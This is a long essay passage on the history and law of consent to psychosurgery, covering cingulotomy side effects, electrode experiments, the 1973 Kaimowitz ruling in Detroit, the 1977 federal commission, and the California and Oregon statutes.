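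The same patients had gained relief they badly wanted. On a ten-point scale, their pain fell only from 8.6 to 6.8, but its interference with their daily lives fell from 9.5 to 4.3. Nearly all had taken opiates before surgery, and fewer than half still did afterward. Most felt the operation had helped.

The pain relief and the loss of motivation after cingulotomy may have the same cause. Cohen, Paul and colleagues (2001), in *Emotional and Personality Changes Following Cingulotomy*, found that pain patients were less tense and less angry after the operation, and that their tension scores were related to their performance on tests of attention and intention. If damage to the cingulate region makes people less inclined to respond to sensations and urges, it could ease pain and also weaken the impulse to start a conversation, and a surgeon could not offer the relief without risking the loss.

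Dougherty's team doubted that these findings applied to their own patients, because the cingulate region may already work badly in people with OCD or depression, leaving them less function to lose. Only one of their 44 patients became apathetic, and the apathy passed within six months. The argument is reasonable, but the team looked for side effects mainly by telephone, with scales for obsessions, depression and everyday functioning. They could have missed patients who answered every question but no longer volunteered remarks.

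Lauro and colleagues cite a study of 25 capsulotomy patients in which 48% responded but half developed apathy and trouble with planning. After surgeons moved the lesion lower in the same bundle of fibres, only one patient in 55 became apathetic. Better placement can apparently spare motivation, but surgeons could make that improvement only because someone had checked the earlier patients for apathy.

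Cohen and his colleagues recommended telling patients before a cingulotomy that they might become less spontaneous and less persistent, and that this might feel like a change in personality. Ruth needed this kind of warning about her violins. A surgeon can give it in a few sentences, and a patient in severe pain might well accept the risk.

### Consenting in order to please

Cathy Wield, a British doctor, had a cingulotomy for depression in Dundee in 2001. In an essay on a website critical of psychiatry, she writes that she agreed to it while she was detained in hospital, on eight psychiatric drugs and having weekly electric shock treatment. She scored in the bottom tenth of what her doctors expected on tests of mental performance. She was told that an independent committee had to be satisfied that she consented freely, and she saw this as an exam she had to pass. The Dundee psychiatrist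 was kind to her, which ward staff had not been for years, and she did not want to let him down. She also wanted to prove to her family and her doctors that she had tried everything.

She signed the form the day before surgery. After recovering, she asked the psychiatrist what the surgeon had done, and he was dismayed that she did not know.

Soon afterwards, while Wield was planning to kill herself, she felt as though floodlights had come on in her brain. Her depression was gone, and within a year she was back at work. Her psychiatrists, who had not expected any benefit for at least nine months, called it a placebo effect. *Anterior cingulotomy for major depression* (2008), a study by researchers in Dundee, found that patients' recovery was related to features of their lesions and argued that this was evidence against a placebo effect, although according to NEJM Clinician the study had only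 eight patients. Wield wonders whether she improved because her doctors had reduced her drugs from eight to three. She later relapsed, recovered again after moving away from psychiatric treatment, and now thinks the operation was unnecessary.

By her own account, her memory of that period is poor, and her present view of psychiatry affects how she tells the story. But her consent was flawed regardless of why she recovered. She had real reasons to agree, and she was so ill that doctors thought she might die without the operation, but she was also trying to satisfy the people assessing her. The committee would have learned more by asking her to explain in her own words what the surgeon would do to her brain than by asking whether she was willing, and it could have postponed the operation when she could not explain it.

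### Electrodes and the wish to change behaviour

Surgeons could also leave a wire in the brain and pass a weak current through it to stimulate the tissue without destroying it. Researchers could then trigger a feeling or an action and learn how the patient interpreted it.

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale, built electrodes he could control by radio. In the early 1960s he stood in a bullring in Córdoba and stopped a charging bull by pressing a button. He presented this as control of aggression, but Valenstein argued that the current may simply have forced the animal to turn aside.

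Delgado's observations of patients are more relevant to consent. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), he describes a man who turned his head and body as if searching for something whenever the current was on. When asked what he was doing, the man took the movement to be his own and gave a reason, such as that he was looking for his slippers or had heard a noise. A normally reserved woman flirted with her interviewer during stimulation and said she wanted to marry him. Such cases are few and come from an enthusiast for brain control, but they suggest that people cannot reliably tell by introspection when someone else has caused what they do or want.

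In 1972 Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, and Charles Moan described their attempt to change the sexual orientation of a 24-year-old man they called patient B-19, who had epilepsy and severe depression and was attracted to men. They placed electrodes in and around the septal region, deep in the front of the brain, where stimulation seemed to cause pleasure. When they gave him a button to stimulate himself, he pressed it as many as 1,500 times in three hours and protested when they took it away. They later stimulated him before showing him heterosexual films, and then arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute in the laboratory.

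Heath and Moan considered the experiment a success. B-19 later reported an affair with a married woman, but also sex with men for money. One man's reports over some months, given to the doctors who had treated him, are poor evidence of a lasting change in desire. His button-pressing shows that he wanted the stimulation intensely, but he may have wanted it more than he liked it.

After the Detroit riot of 1967, the Boston neurosurgeons Vernon Mark and William Sweet and psychiatrist Frank Ervin wrote to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that poverty alone could not explain the rioting, since most people in the slums did not riot, and that doctors should look for brain disease in those who did. According to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare notice, they suggested that diagnosis and surgery might prevent some of this violence. Mark and Ervin expanded on the idea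 in *Violence and the Brain* (1970), which describes patients with epilepsy and violent rages. They placed electrodes in the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and anger, to find where to make a lesion.

One of Mark and Ervin's patients was an engineer they called Thomas R. Stimulation at one point in his amygdala relaxed him, and while relaxed, he agreed to let them destroy part of it. Twelve hours later the effect had worn off, and the idea enraged him. He refused all further treatment, and it took them weeks to persuade him. To their credit, the doctors did not treat his first agreement as final. But he had given it while the stimulation was briefly producing the temperament that the operation was supposed to make permanent. Mark and Ervin reported that his rages stopped after surgery, but the psychiatrist Peter Breggin, who traced him, reported that he was too disturbed to work.

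### Relief for the patient or conformity for others

Breggin and other critics had some grounds for fearing that governments would use such operations against black people, prisoners and political dissidents. Three California prisoners had undergone brain surgery by 1972, and in 1973 a court stopped a state-funded experiment on aggression in Michigan that was to begin with a man confined in a mental hospital. But most patients were middle-class people referred by private psychiatrists. The most active surgeons told Valenstein that, by their own count, one of 600 patients was black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic. Nobody had reliable data on how many patients lived in institutions. Jesse Barber, a black neurosurgeon at Howard University, worried that opposition to psychosurgery was keeping black patients from an operation that might help them.

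Ervin replied to the critics that surgery was a poor tool for controlling a population, because it needs a skilled team for every patient and is hard to do in secret, whereas drugs are easy to give widely. The psychiatrist Willard Gaylin made a similar point to a Senate committee, adding television and compulsory schooling as easier methods. Their argument is persuasive about mass control, but a prison or hospital only has to control the people inside it, and one operation may be enough to deal with a troublesome inmate.

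Casey (2015), in *The Surgical Elimination of Violence?*, argues that official inquiries rebutted the charge of a political plot but didn't settle the dispute, because the critics were asking what the surgery was ultimately for, while the investigators concentrated on standards and procedures. The critics' question can be applied to each case by asking whether the patient would still want the change if nobody else minded the way he was.

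Cohen's pain patients would surely want treatment even if nobody disapproved of their condition, and so would most people who wash their hands compulsively. B-19 is much less likely to have wanted it. In 1972 American psychiatrists still classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and nearly every state treated sex between men as a crime. Even if he asked Heath to change him, he may have done so mostly because other people disapproved. Heath could have treated his depression, which would have troubled him in any society, without trying to change whom he desired.

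Violence is a harder case because other people have good reason to object to it. Thomas R.'s family had a right to be safe from him, and that could justify restraining him or keeping him away from them. He may also have dreaded his own rages, in which case an operation to end them could count as treatment. That argument does not apply to someone who threw a stone in the riots because of how the police behaved. He had not complained of his anger, and an operation to remove it would not have changed the police's behavior.

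## The Detroit ruling of 1973 on consent to brain surgery

John Doe was to be the first subject of the Michigan experiment on aggression. In October 1972, after more than 17 years in a state hospital, he signed a form asking to take part. The form said that ordinary treatment had not enabled him to control his "outbursts of rage". In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), three judges of the Wayne County Circuit Court in Detroit held that neither he nor any other patient detained in the state's mental health system could validly consent to experimental brain surgery.

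### The experiment and its only candidate

A county court had committed Doe in January 1955, when he was 18, as a "criminal sexual psychopath". Prosecutors had charged him with murdering and then raping a student nurse at a hospital where he was a patient, but he never stood trial. Michigan repealed the law on sexual psychopaths in 1968 but continued to hold him under another statute.

Ernst Rodin and Jacques Gottlieb, doctors at the state's Lafayette Clinic in Detroit, wanted to compare two ways of controlling aggression in 24 such men. Some would have surgery on the amygdala, and the others would take cyproterone acetate, a drug that acts on male hormones. The doctors found only one man suitable for surgery and decided to go ahead with him.

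Even Doe was a doubtful choice. Jay Alexander Gold notes in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a law review comment on the case, that a psychiatrist who had read Doe's whole history testified that he would be "very hard-pressed" to find one episode of uncontrollable anger in it. Vernon Mark, who co-wrote *Violence and the Brain*, had also warned Rodin. In a memo of August 1972, Rodin reported Mark's view that doctors had no ethical right to operate on the amygdala of patients without epilepsy. Rodin had retorted that Mark's own book was misleading.

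The consent form said the doctors would first put fine wires into Doe's brain to record its activity and pass weak currents through it. It said the current might make him want to commit an aggressive or sexual act, but that enough people would be in the room to control him. If the doctors found an abnormal area, they would then destroy it or cut it out. The listed risks included infection, bleeding, paralysis, trouble with speech and thinking, and death. The list left out apathy and blunted emotions, which the judges later found that psychosurgery causes, so the doctors had warned Doe about a passing desire but not about a lasting change in his motivation.

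His parents signed the form too, though they later testified that they had agreed only to the wires. One three-person committee reviewed the science and another reviewed Doe's consent. Both approved, but Rodin, the researcher, had set up both committees himself, so their review was only weakly independent.

The doctors planned to insert the wires around 15 January 1973. Early that month Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal services lawyer, heard of the plan, told the *Detroit Free Press* and sued. Ralph Slovenko, a law professor and member of the committee that had approved Doe's consent, writes in *Psychosurgery* that Kaimowitz did so without seeing or consulting Doe.

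After the publicity, Gordon Yudashkin, director of the state's mental health department, cancelled the project. In March the judges found Doe's detention unconstitutional, and after hearing him testify they ordered his release. They still ruled on consent, because nothing prevented the state from reviving the experiment.

### Why Doe's signature was not enough

The judges took their standard from the Nuremberg Code, ten principles for experiments on human beings that an American military tribunal set out when it tried Nazi doctors after the Second World War. They required consent to be competent, knowing and voluntary, and thought a detained patient's consent to this operation fell short on all three.

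Doe could apparently understand the operation, and the project accepted only patients with an IQ of at least 80. The judges still held that confinement had weakened his capacity to consent. Hospital staff made most decisions for their patients, and Doe testified that it was extraordinary for Yudashkin to ask whether he would accept brain surgery. The judges thought that people who live like this for years tend to lose their sense of self-worth and of the value of their minds and bodies.

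Gold objects that no evidence showed Doe was unable to understand the experiment, and that confinement affects how freely a patient chooses, not whether he is competent. On the usual definition of capacity, Gold is mostly right. But separating freedom from competence makes it easy to miss a real problem the judges had noticed: confinement may have changed Doe's values before anyone asked for his consent. A man who has come to care little about his own mind can understand every risk on a consent form and still give those risks too little weight. Ruth's case was different because her values changed after she consented, as a result of the treatment.

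The judges found that knowledgeable consent was "literally impossible" because doctors understood so little about the amygdala's part in behaviour. Witnesses agreed that the surgery could not guarantee that a dangerously violent man would be safe to release. After operations on the amygdala, some patients had become placid, but others had suffered worse rages.

The judges' argument about free choice relied most on Doe's own testimony. The hospital controlled whether he could have a lamp in his room or picnic on the grounds with his family, and after 17 years such things mattered a great deal to him. He said he had agreed to surgery partly to show the doctors that he was cooperative. According to Slovenko, he also hoped to improve his chances of release, though he said nobody had pressured him.

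Luxenberg reports in *The Brain on Trial*, a student newspaper's account of the case, that the first approach came in May 1972 from Yudashkin, who ran the system that was holding Doe. Andrew Watson, the psychiatrist who had read Doe's history, disliked the word "coercion" because it implied that someone was doing it deliberately. He preferred to speak of a pressure to accede, and thought it severe enough to rule out high-risk experiments with questionable gain.

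On 12 January 1973, days before the planned operation, Slovenko asked Doe whether surgery was a way to get out of detention. Doe said no, "but it would be a step in obtaining my release". He added that he would want it even if he were free, provided tests showed it would help. In late March, after the judges had found his detention unconstitutional, he told them he had changed his mind about the surgery.

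The judges asked readers to compare Doe's answers before and after his release, implying that freedom had changed his mind. It may have, but by then he had also read articles and a book about psychosurgery and become more aware of the risks. He gained freedom and information at almost the same time, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference. Both explanations cast doubt on the consent form he signed in October, since the first means he had not chosen freely and the second means his doctors and the committee had not made sure he understood.

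Doe also testified that he had settled down since leaving Ionia, the hospital where he had spent those years, and that his troubling feelings had decreased considerably. His anger may have had as much to do with living at Ionia as with his amygdala.

### Parents, guardians and accepted operations

The judges explained only briefly why they rejected the parents' consent. They wrote that a guardian cannot agree to something the patient could not legally agree to alone. At first this seems to defeat the purpose of surrogate consent.

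Gold offers two better reasons. If nobody knows what an operation will do, parents don't know either. And if guardians could consent for patients without capacity, while detained patients with capacity could not consent for themselves, researchers could experiment on the least able patients in ways the law barred for everyone else in the hospital. The history of lobotomy also supports the judges' caution, since Howard Dully's father consented to a lobotomy that Dully knew nothing about.

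Under the ruling, detained patients could still consent to accepted brain operations. The judges said the case did not cover procedures such as removing a tumour or treating clearly diagnosed epilepsy. Patients might one day be able to consent to amygdala surgery for aggression as well, if it stopped being experimental and suitable review was in place.

The judges needed a reason to treat Doe differently from an equally confined patient with a brain tumour. They reasoned that the more dangerous and uncertain a procedure is, the surer doctors must be that the patient has truly consented. It matters less if a patient agrees to have his appendix out partly to please the doctor, because he has good reason to agree anyway. Doe had no comparable medical reason, so his wish to please and his hope of release could easily have led him to agree.

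### Freedom to generate ideas

The judges could have stopped after finding the consent invalid, but they also argued that the Constitution prevented a detained patient from giving effective consent. They relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A chatbot company has since invoked the same amendment to defend its product's output.

The judges argued that freedom to express ideas means nothing without freedom to generate them. Psychosurgery often blunts emotions and deadens memory, and it can limit a person's ability to form new ideas. Because the state was holding Doe and would have been responsible for the operation, the surgery would have been a state restriction on his speech, and the state had shown no compelling reason for it. The judges added that the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court had already applied to contraception and abortion, must protect a person's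 mind at least as strongly as it protects the marital bed.

Doe's court-appointed lawyers had made a different constitutional argument in *Experimental Neurosurgery* (Burt and Allen, 1973). They argued that psychosurgery compelled by the state would be cruel and unusual punishment, and that state compulsion would taint any consent a detained patient seemed to give. The judges did not decide whether such surgery was cruel and unusual punishment.

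The judges' First Amendment argument has a gap, because a right to refuse state intervention in your mind normally includes a right to accept it, as patients do when they agree to psychotherapy in a public hospital. Critics whose objections the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published in 1977 made this point about people who are competent to choose. Gold suggests that the judges must have meant that surgery violates the Constitution only without valid consent. That reading makes sense, but it doesn't fit their wording, and it makes the constitutional argument depend on the consent argument they had already made.

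Others feared the argument had no natural limit. *The Devil's Advocate*, a column in a journal of psychiatry and law, suggested that it might also apply to medication and psychotherapy, and that the worst offender might be the educational system. Gold thinks surgery differs from these influences because its effects are immediate and extensive, it physically enters the brain, and a patient under anaesthetic cannot resist it. He concedes in a footnote that subliminal advertising or a massive propaganda campaign might be harder to distinguish from surgery.

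The argument could also favour surgery. Gold imagines a patient whose violent attacks keep him on the back ward of a mental hospital. If an operation reliably ended the attacks, he might think and speak more freely than he ever had. So whether an operation protects or damages the ability to generate ideas depends on its effects on the patient, and nobody could confidently say what effects this one would have had on Doe.

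### Whether the ruling denied patients a choice

The judges overstated their claim about knowledge. Gold points out that if there was too little information for Doe to consent, there was too little for anyone, including a volunteer who could leave the hospital at any time. All experiments carry unknown risks, so the same reasoning could bar every experimental treatment.

The briefs filed for Doe and for the American Orthopsychiatric Association argued more narrowly that the lack of knowledge ruled out consent only in combination with the patients' confinement. In their view, the lack of knowledge put the operation at the very edge of what the law allows, and confinement made it doubtful whether the patients' consent was voluntary. This is a better argument than the one in the opinion because it explains why a free volunteer might be able to take the same risk.

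In *Psychosurgery and the Medical Control of Violence* (1977), the law professor Samuel Shuman objected that the ruling denied detained patients treatment that might help them. He wrote that "committed people deserve every opportunity for improvement" and that judges without scientific training should not decide what is medically worthwhile. Lawyers for the doctors had likewise wanted courts to judge each consent individually, based on what the doctor told the patient and in what circumstances.

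After Kaimowitz sued, 13 of the 23 other men under consideration at Ionia wrote to him that they would rather not be asked. The defendants argued that these refusals showed confinement had not destroyed the men's power to choose. The judges replied that nobody had tried to get these men to agree. That is a good answer, because it is easier to write to a sympathetic lawyer than to refuse the director of the system that is holding you. Still, the letters show that long confinement did not leave everyone ready to accept anything.

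Even then, Doe went on local television to repeat that he wanted the operation. When he had visited Slovenko's seminar in late 1972, those present disagreed about why he wanted it. Some thought he wanted to get out. Others thought he felt guilty and hoped to contribute to science, or that he trusted the doctors because nobody else had shown an interest in him for nearly 18 years. Guilt about a killing could be a motive of his own, but the judges were ruling on all detained patients and had no reason to find out whether it was. Trusting the doctors for that reason is more worrying, and resembles Cathy Wield's wish to please her psychiatrist.

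It might have been possible to protect Doe without barring everyone in his position. In 1965 the Harvard law professor Paul Freund had proposed that researchers in prisons should never offer parole in return for taking part, and that parole boards should not routinely turn down prisoners who didn't. Applied to hospitals, his rule would have required people unconnected with the experiment to decide on Doe's release and privileges, and to convince him that his answer would make no difference. Convincing him would have been hard, because he had spent half his life trying to please the staff. Robert Burt, one of Doe's lawyers, thought that even after release Doe would not be free to consent as long as the state could threaten to commit him again.

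Gold also criticizes the line between experimental and accepted operations, since doctors have to try a treatment on somebody before it can become accepted. People who are repeatedly and severely violent are mostly in institutions, so the ruling might prevent research on the treatments they need most. He would ask instead whether researchers in the field consider the procedure reasonable on the evidence, and he thinks Rodin's proposal would have failed that test too. But researchers might well have called lobotomy reasonable in 1949, when Moniz received the Nobel Prize. Testimony in the case also suggested that there might be enough volunteers who were not detained. If so, researchers could have started with them, and the ban would have delayed treatment for detained patients.

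The ban seems right for the operation the judges were considering. The evidence of benefit was poor, the consent form left out some of the most likely harms, and Doe had reasons to agree that had nothing to do with his health. The ban would be harder to defend if an experimental operation had shown good early results in free volunteers and was offered to a detained patient who was suffering badly and whose release did not depend on whether he consented.

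### How much authority the ruling had

The ruling came from a county trial court, so it did not bind other courts. The National Institute of Mental Health declared itself in "full and complete accord" with it, but by 1977 the national commission on psychosurgery doubted that the ruling's approach would still prevail. In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), the California Court of Appeal called the Detroit opinion "instructive and persuasive" but noted that it did not seem to appear in any official report, and cited it only as a secondary authority.

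Gold expected very few similar cases, because a patient who does not want an experiment can withdraw his consent. Doe did withdraw his, but only after a lawyer had sued without being asked to by Doe, the state had cancelled the project, and the judges had found that the hospital had no right to hold him.

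## The 1977 inquiry and the laws on who may authorize psychosurgery

The Detroit ruling bound no other court, so in most of the United States a surgeon still needed only the consent of the patient or a relative. Two months later, Senator Beall of Maryland proposed a two-year moratorium on psychosurgery in hospitals that took federal money. The Senate dropped the proposal because Congress knew too little to justify it, and in 1974 Congress asked a new national commission on research with human subjects to study psychosurgery. The eleven commissioners included doctors, lawyers, ethicists and the civil rights leader Dorothy Height. They finished their report in March 1977, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published it for comment that May.

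### Which operations counted as psychosurgery

Congress had defined psychosurgery as brain surgery on normal tissue to change a person's behaviour or emotions, or on diseased tissue if such a change was the "sole object" of the operation. The commission replaced "sole" with "primary". Otherwise a surgeon could have avoided the rules by adding a minor second purpose, such as reducing seizures.

The commission's definition of psychosurgery covered not only cutting but also implanted electrodes, direct stimulation of the brain, ultrasound, lasers and substances applied directly to brain tissue. It excluded electric shock treatment, the removal of tumours, and surgery for movement disorders, among which the commission counted Parkinson's disease and epilepsy. It also excluded pain surgery that blocked the pain signal itself, but included operations that left the sensation intact and made the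 patient mind it less.

The definition depends on the surgeon's purpose, so it misses operations that change motivation by accident. *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (Chandler, Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) mentions two people who received electrodes for Parkinson's disease and whose long-standing OCD unexpectedly eased. An unwelcome change after the same operation would also have fallen outside the commission's rules. Chandler and colleagues doubt that the law should separate mental illness from brain disease at all, since a patient with a visible brain disease may be just as vulnerable as one without.

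A committee could not practically review every operation that might alter motivation, because that would include much ordinary brain surgery. But surgeons can warn patients about such changes and check for them afterwards without a committee.

### Safeguards for four groups of patients

The commission wanted a local review board to approve each operation, as such boards already did for research on people. The board would check that the surgeon was competent, the operation suited the patient, someone would test the patient before and after, and the patient had given informed consent. For patients who were less free or less able to decide, the commission also wanted approval from a national board, a court or both. The national board would judge whether a particular operation had "demonstrable benefit" for a particular disorder.

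| Patient | Patient's consent | Surrogate consent | Local board | National board | Court | Effect of an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult living outside an institution | Required | None | Must approve | No role | No role | Stops the operation |
| Adult living voluntarily in a mental institution | Required | None | Must approve | Must find demonstrable benefit | No role | Stops the operation |
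| Adult who is a prisoner, detained, under guardianship or unable to consent | Required if able | From a guardian, if the patient is unable | Must approve, at a hospital separate from the place of confinement | Must find demonstrable benefit | Must approve, with a lawyer for the patient | Stops the operation, even if a guardian consents |
| Child | Not required | From both parents if available, or a guardian | Must approve | Must have good reason to expect benefit in children | Must approve, with a lawyer for the child | A mature child's objection stops the operation; the board considers a younger child's feelings |

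If a local board believed that a patient was unable to consent, the rules for incapable adults applied, even if the patient lived at home. Such a patient could not have the operation if state law did not let guardians consent to psychosurgery or if no court would take the case.

An adult's objection was final, even if a court had declared the patient incompetent. That rule would have spared Roman Tritz, the pilot who fought off the orderlies, from surgery. A guardian could consent for a patient who was unable to decide, but not for one who objected. This distinction makes sense for surgery because a patient who refuses by mistake can still have the operation later, but lost brain tissue cannot be restored.

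The commission also wanted surgeons to show, as far as possible, that an operation helped people outside institutions before offering it to anyone inside. But the national board could instead rely on evidence from institutional patients treated before 1977 or abroad, and if neither kind of evidence was feasible, it could accept a persuasive scientific rationale. Accepting a rationale alone was a weakness, since Moniz had persuaded many doctors with little more than that.

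Finally, surgeons would have to report every operation and its outcome to the government, much as doctors report certain infectious diseases.

### Why the commission rejected a ban and the Detroit rule

People who wanted a ban told the commission that governments might use psychosurgery to control people, and that the operations were dangerous and did not work. The commission answered the first argument by saying that surgeons should operate only to treat the individual patient, and it expected the reviews to enforce this. On the second, it thought the results of the two studies it had paid for were enough to rebut the claim that all psychosurgery was unsafe and ineffective, but not enough to make any of the operations accepted practice.

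The commission agreed with the Detroit judges that confinement can weaken a person's ability to choose freely. Unlike the judges, it thought it unfair to presume this of every detained patient, with no chance to prove otherwise, and so deny all of them treatments that might help. It added that the judges had heard evidence about amygdala surgery, while its own evidence concerned four other operations that seemed less risky.

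That last point does not count against the judges. In *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, an editorial published that summer, the law professor George Annas objected that the commission had studied no detained patients and no amygdala surgery for violence, and the Detroit case involved both. The argument from fairness is stronger because it doesn't depend on the commission's studies. A woman detained with severe depression might want a cingulotomy for her own sake, and the Detroit rule would have denied her an operation that a neighbour living at home could have.

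John Doe would probably not have had his operation under the commission's rules either. His parents' signatures would have had no effect, since he could apparently decide for himself. The national board would have had to find that amygdala surgery helped with aggression, and the evidence for that was poor. A judge would then have heard from Doe's own lawyer.

The commission also told boards and courts to make sure that nobody had obtained a prisoner's consent by promising release. This would have helped Doe less, because a court can forbid promises of release more easily than it can stop a prisoner from hoping for it.

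### King's dissent and Annas's criticism

Patricia King, a commissioner and law professor at Georgetown University, agreed that a ban would be wrong. She dissented because the commission required a court's approval for detained patients but not for patients who were in institutions voluntarily. The commission had no data showing that the two groups differed in any way that mattered. King suggested that some "voluntary" patients might have entered hospital in exchange for reduced criminal charges, although she did not know whether this happened. She called it "outrageous" to let local boards decide whether people in institutions were able to consent.

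King seems right about this. A year earlier the California Court of Appeal had observed that "voluntary" often meant only that a patient had not formally protested against being in hospital. Such a patient depends on the staff for the same small comforts that mattered so much to Doe. A court hearing would have taken time and money, but few people had psychosurgery, so there would have been few hearings.

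King also abstained on a recommendation that the government support research into psychosurgery, fearing that people would take it as an endorsement. Annas went further and said that a body set up to protect research subjects should not promote research at all. He wanted the government to send the whole report back.

Annas objected mainly to the commission's definition of psychosurgery, which included operations that eased the emotional response to pain. This added 15 pain patients to the commission's studies, 11 of them successes. Without them, Annas calculated, the success rate fell from more than half to about 43%. Of the 46 remaining patients, 20 had undergone more than one operation. If their earlier operations counted as failures, the rate fell below 30%, lower than a published estimate of how often surgery works as a placebo.

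The calculation is a useful warning to a patient asking what one operation is likely to do for her. It is weaker evidence against psychosurgery as a treatment, because a patient who recovers after a second operation has still recovered, and the placebo estimate did not come from patients like these. Annas was right that pain results should not be used as evidence about depression or OCD, but he was wrong to want pain operations left out of the rules, since Cohen's pain patients lost some spontaneity after cingulotomy. The commission needed a broad definition to decide whom to protect, but it should have reported the results for each illness separately.

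Annas also worried that the basic requirement for local review would lapse once researchers had shown that an operation was safe and effective. He thought effective psychosurgery would be more dangerous to society than ineffective psychosurgery, because officials would be tempted to use it on prisoners and dissidents. He had a point about temptation, but the commission's requirement that a court approve surgery on prisoners and children would not lapse in this way.

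His most practical suggestion was to have every patient appear in person before the board. The commission had left this optional and would normally have withheld the patient's name from the board to protect privacy, so a board could have approved an operation without meeting the patient. Cathy Wield's case shows the danger, since she signed her consent form without being able to say what the surgeon would do. A closed hearing would have protected privacy nearly as well and let the board ask patients what they understood about the operation.

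### The government's answer in 1978

Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, replied in November 1978. His department's *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978) reports about 400 operations a year by some 60 surgeons, four of whom did nearly half of those performed in 1973. Annas, also using the commission's statistics, had given about 500 operations a year and 140 surgeons for 1971 to 1973. On either count, psychosurgery was rare enough that the government could have tracked every case cheaply.

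Califano praised the recommendations but did not impose them. Nearly all psychosurgery took place in private practice, and the department had "no clear authority" to regulate it there. Federal officials judged the safety of drugs and medical devices but had no equivalent procedure for operations. Califano decided not to ask Congress for new powers, on the grounds that psychosurgery was rare, often helped, seldom did harm and was not a tool of social control.

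Instead, the department would help professional organizations set up a Joint Committee on Psychosurgery. The committee would write guidelines, arrange for hospitals to form local review panels, collect results and study consent in patients with limited capacity. Nobody would have to obey the committee, but the department expected professional standards, peer pressure and fear of malpractice suits to make surgeons comply.

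The department also promised stricter regulations than the commission had proposed for psychosurgery done in its own hospitals or paid for with its money. They would ban the surgery for prisoners, children, involuntarily confined patients, legally incompetent patients and anyone whose own doctor judged them unable to consent. The department admitted that some of these people might benefit most from the surgery, and said it could lift the ban if the evidence improved.

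The ban would have protected very few people. The department's own health service did not perform or pay for psychosurgery, and Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, paid for few operations, if any. A private surgeon operating on a child would still have been subject only to state law and any panel the hospital chose to set up.

It is unclear whether the committee met or the department issued the regulations. Chandler and colleagues list psychosurgery laws in several American states but no federal one. That suggests the regulations never took effect, although the researchers focused on state law in their search of American legislation.

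A voluntary system could work. Chandler and colleagues describe a review board that Dutch psychiatrists and neurosurgeons set up on their own in the 1970s. It came to review Belgian cases too and was still operating decades later. The Dutch Health Council, which advises the government, called it a good example of self-regulation. But such a board depends on surgeons agreeing to submit their cases, and it has little power over those who refuse.

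### California and Oregon

Without federal rules, American patients' protection depended on their state. In 1974, California passed a law requiring three doctors to approve each operation unanimously. A woman the court called Betty Roe wanted psychosurgery, and another, Jane Doe, thought she might need more electric shock treatment. They and three doctors sued, arguing that the law interfered with their privacy, their freedom of thought and their access to treatment.

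The Detroit judges had relied on freedom of thought to stop surgeons from operating on a patient's brain. In *Aden v. Younger*, the California Court of Appeal recognized that mental illness also restricts thought, so a law that keeps a patient from treatment may leave her less free. The state therefore needed a compelling reason for each obstacle it put between her and treatment.

The judges accepted that a committee could check whether a patient was able to decide and was deciding freely. They found it harder to justify letting the committee refuse a patient who passed both tests. They thought the state had good enough reasons to allow this for psychosurgery, because the operation was experimental and irreversible, money could not make up for a bad result, and the treating doctor might not be the most objective judge of whether it was suitable. They held that the choice of electric shock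 treatment, which was better established and less hazardous, belonged to the competent patient and her doctor.

The court still struck down the section on psychosurgery for other reasons. It found the requirement that surgery be "critically needed" too vague. It also found that the law invaded the patient's privacy by making doctors explain her condition to a relative, and that it gave her too little notice and opportunity to be heard.

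The California Legislature's replacement law, *Welfare and Institutions Code § 5326.6* (1976), is still in force. It requires the patient's written consent, and doctors inform a relative only if the patient agrees. Three doctors, two of them appointed by the local mental health director, must examine the patient and all agree that the patient has capacity, that other suitable treatments have failed and that surgery is the least drastic option left. The law also bars psychosurgery on minors and lets patients withdraw consent at any time, orally or in writing.

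The surgeon must then wait at least 72 hours after the patient signs. Thomas R., who agreed to surgery during stimulation, changed his mind within twelve hours. A waiting period is a small burden for a patient who has been ill for years, and it can reveal whether consent depends on a passing mood. It would not have helped Ruth, whose values changed later.

California goes further than the commission by refusing surrogate consent. The state's law on health-care decisions gives nobody the power to consent to psychosurgery on a patient's behalf (*Probate Code section 4652*). Unlike the Detroit rule, California law allows prisoners with capacity to have psychosurgery, but a judge must approve it. Under *Penal Code section 2679*, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence that the treatment would help, that there is a compelling reason for it and that no less onerous treatment would suffice.

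The prison law, the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 2670*, begins by declaring a right against enforced interference with a person's "thought processes, states of mind, and patterns of mentation". When a warden sought permission in 2021 to give an inmate electric shock treatment, the California Court of Appeal (2022) found that no appellate court had ever addressed the law. It held that a judge deciding for an inmate who lacks capacity must consider whether he had expressed views, while competent, that would rule out the treatment. This gives the inmate's earlier self some say over his later treatment, but only when he can no longer decide for himself.

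Oregon had acted first, with a 1973 law that set up a nine-member board. The governor appointed its members, who included lay people, and the board held a hearing on each patient's consent before it considered the medical case. Guardians could consent for patients who lacked capacity, and anyone too poor to hire a lawyer could have one appointed. The commission thought this model should survive a constitutional challenge.

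The Oregon Legislature repealed it in 1981. The same act amended the list of reasons a doctor can lose a medical licence. In the 2025 edition of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes*, that list includes "performing psychosurgery". The term covers operations that destroy brain tissue mainly to alter thoughts, emotions or behaviour, with exceptions for well-defined diseases such as tumours, epilepsy and certain kinds of chronic pain. A surgeon might argue that severe OCD is also a well-defined disease, but could lose their licence if the argument failed.

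Oregon treats implanted electrodes differently. The Oregon Medical Board's *Deep Brain Stimulation & Functional Neurosurgery* (2013, amended 2023) calls deep brain stimulation an accepted treatment and says the board will not discipline qualified doctors who perform it properly. The state used to review each patient's consent, but now it sorts operations by whether they destroy tissue. That distinction makes sense with regard to permanence, but a patient who agrees to electrodes no longer gets the public hearing on her consent that the 1973 law gave patients facing surgery.

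### Britain and Australia

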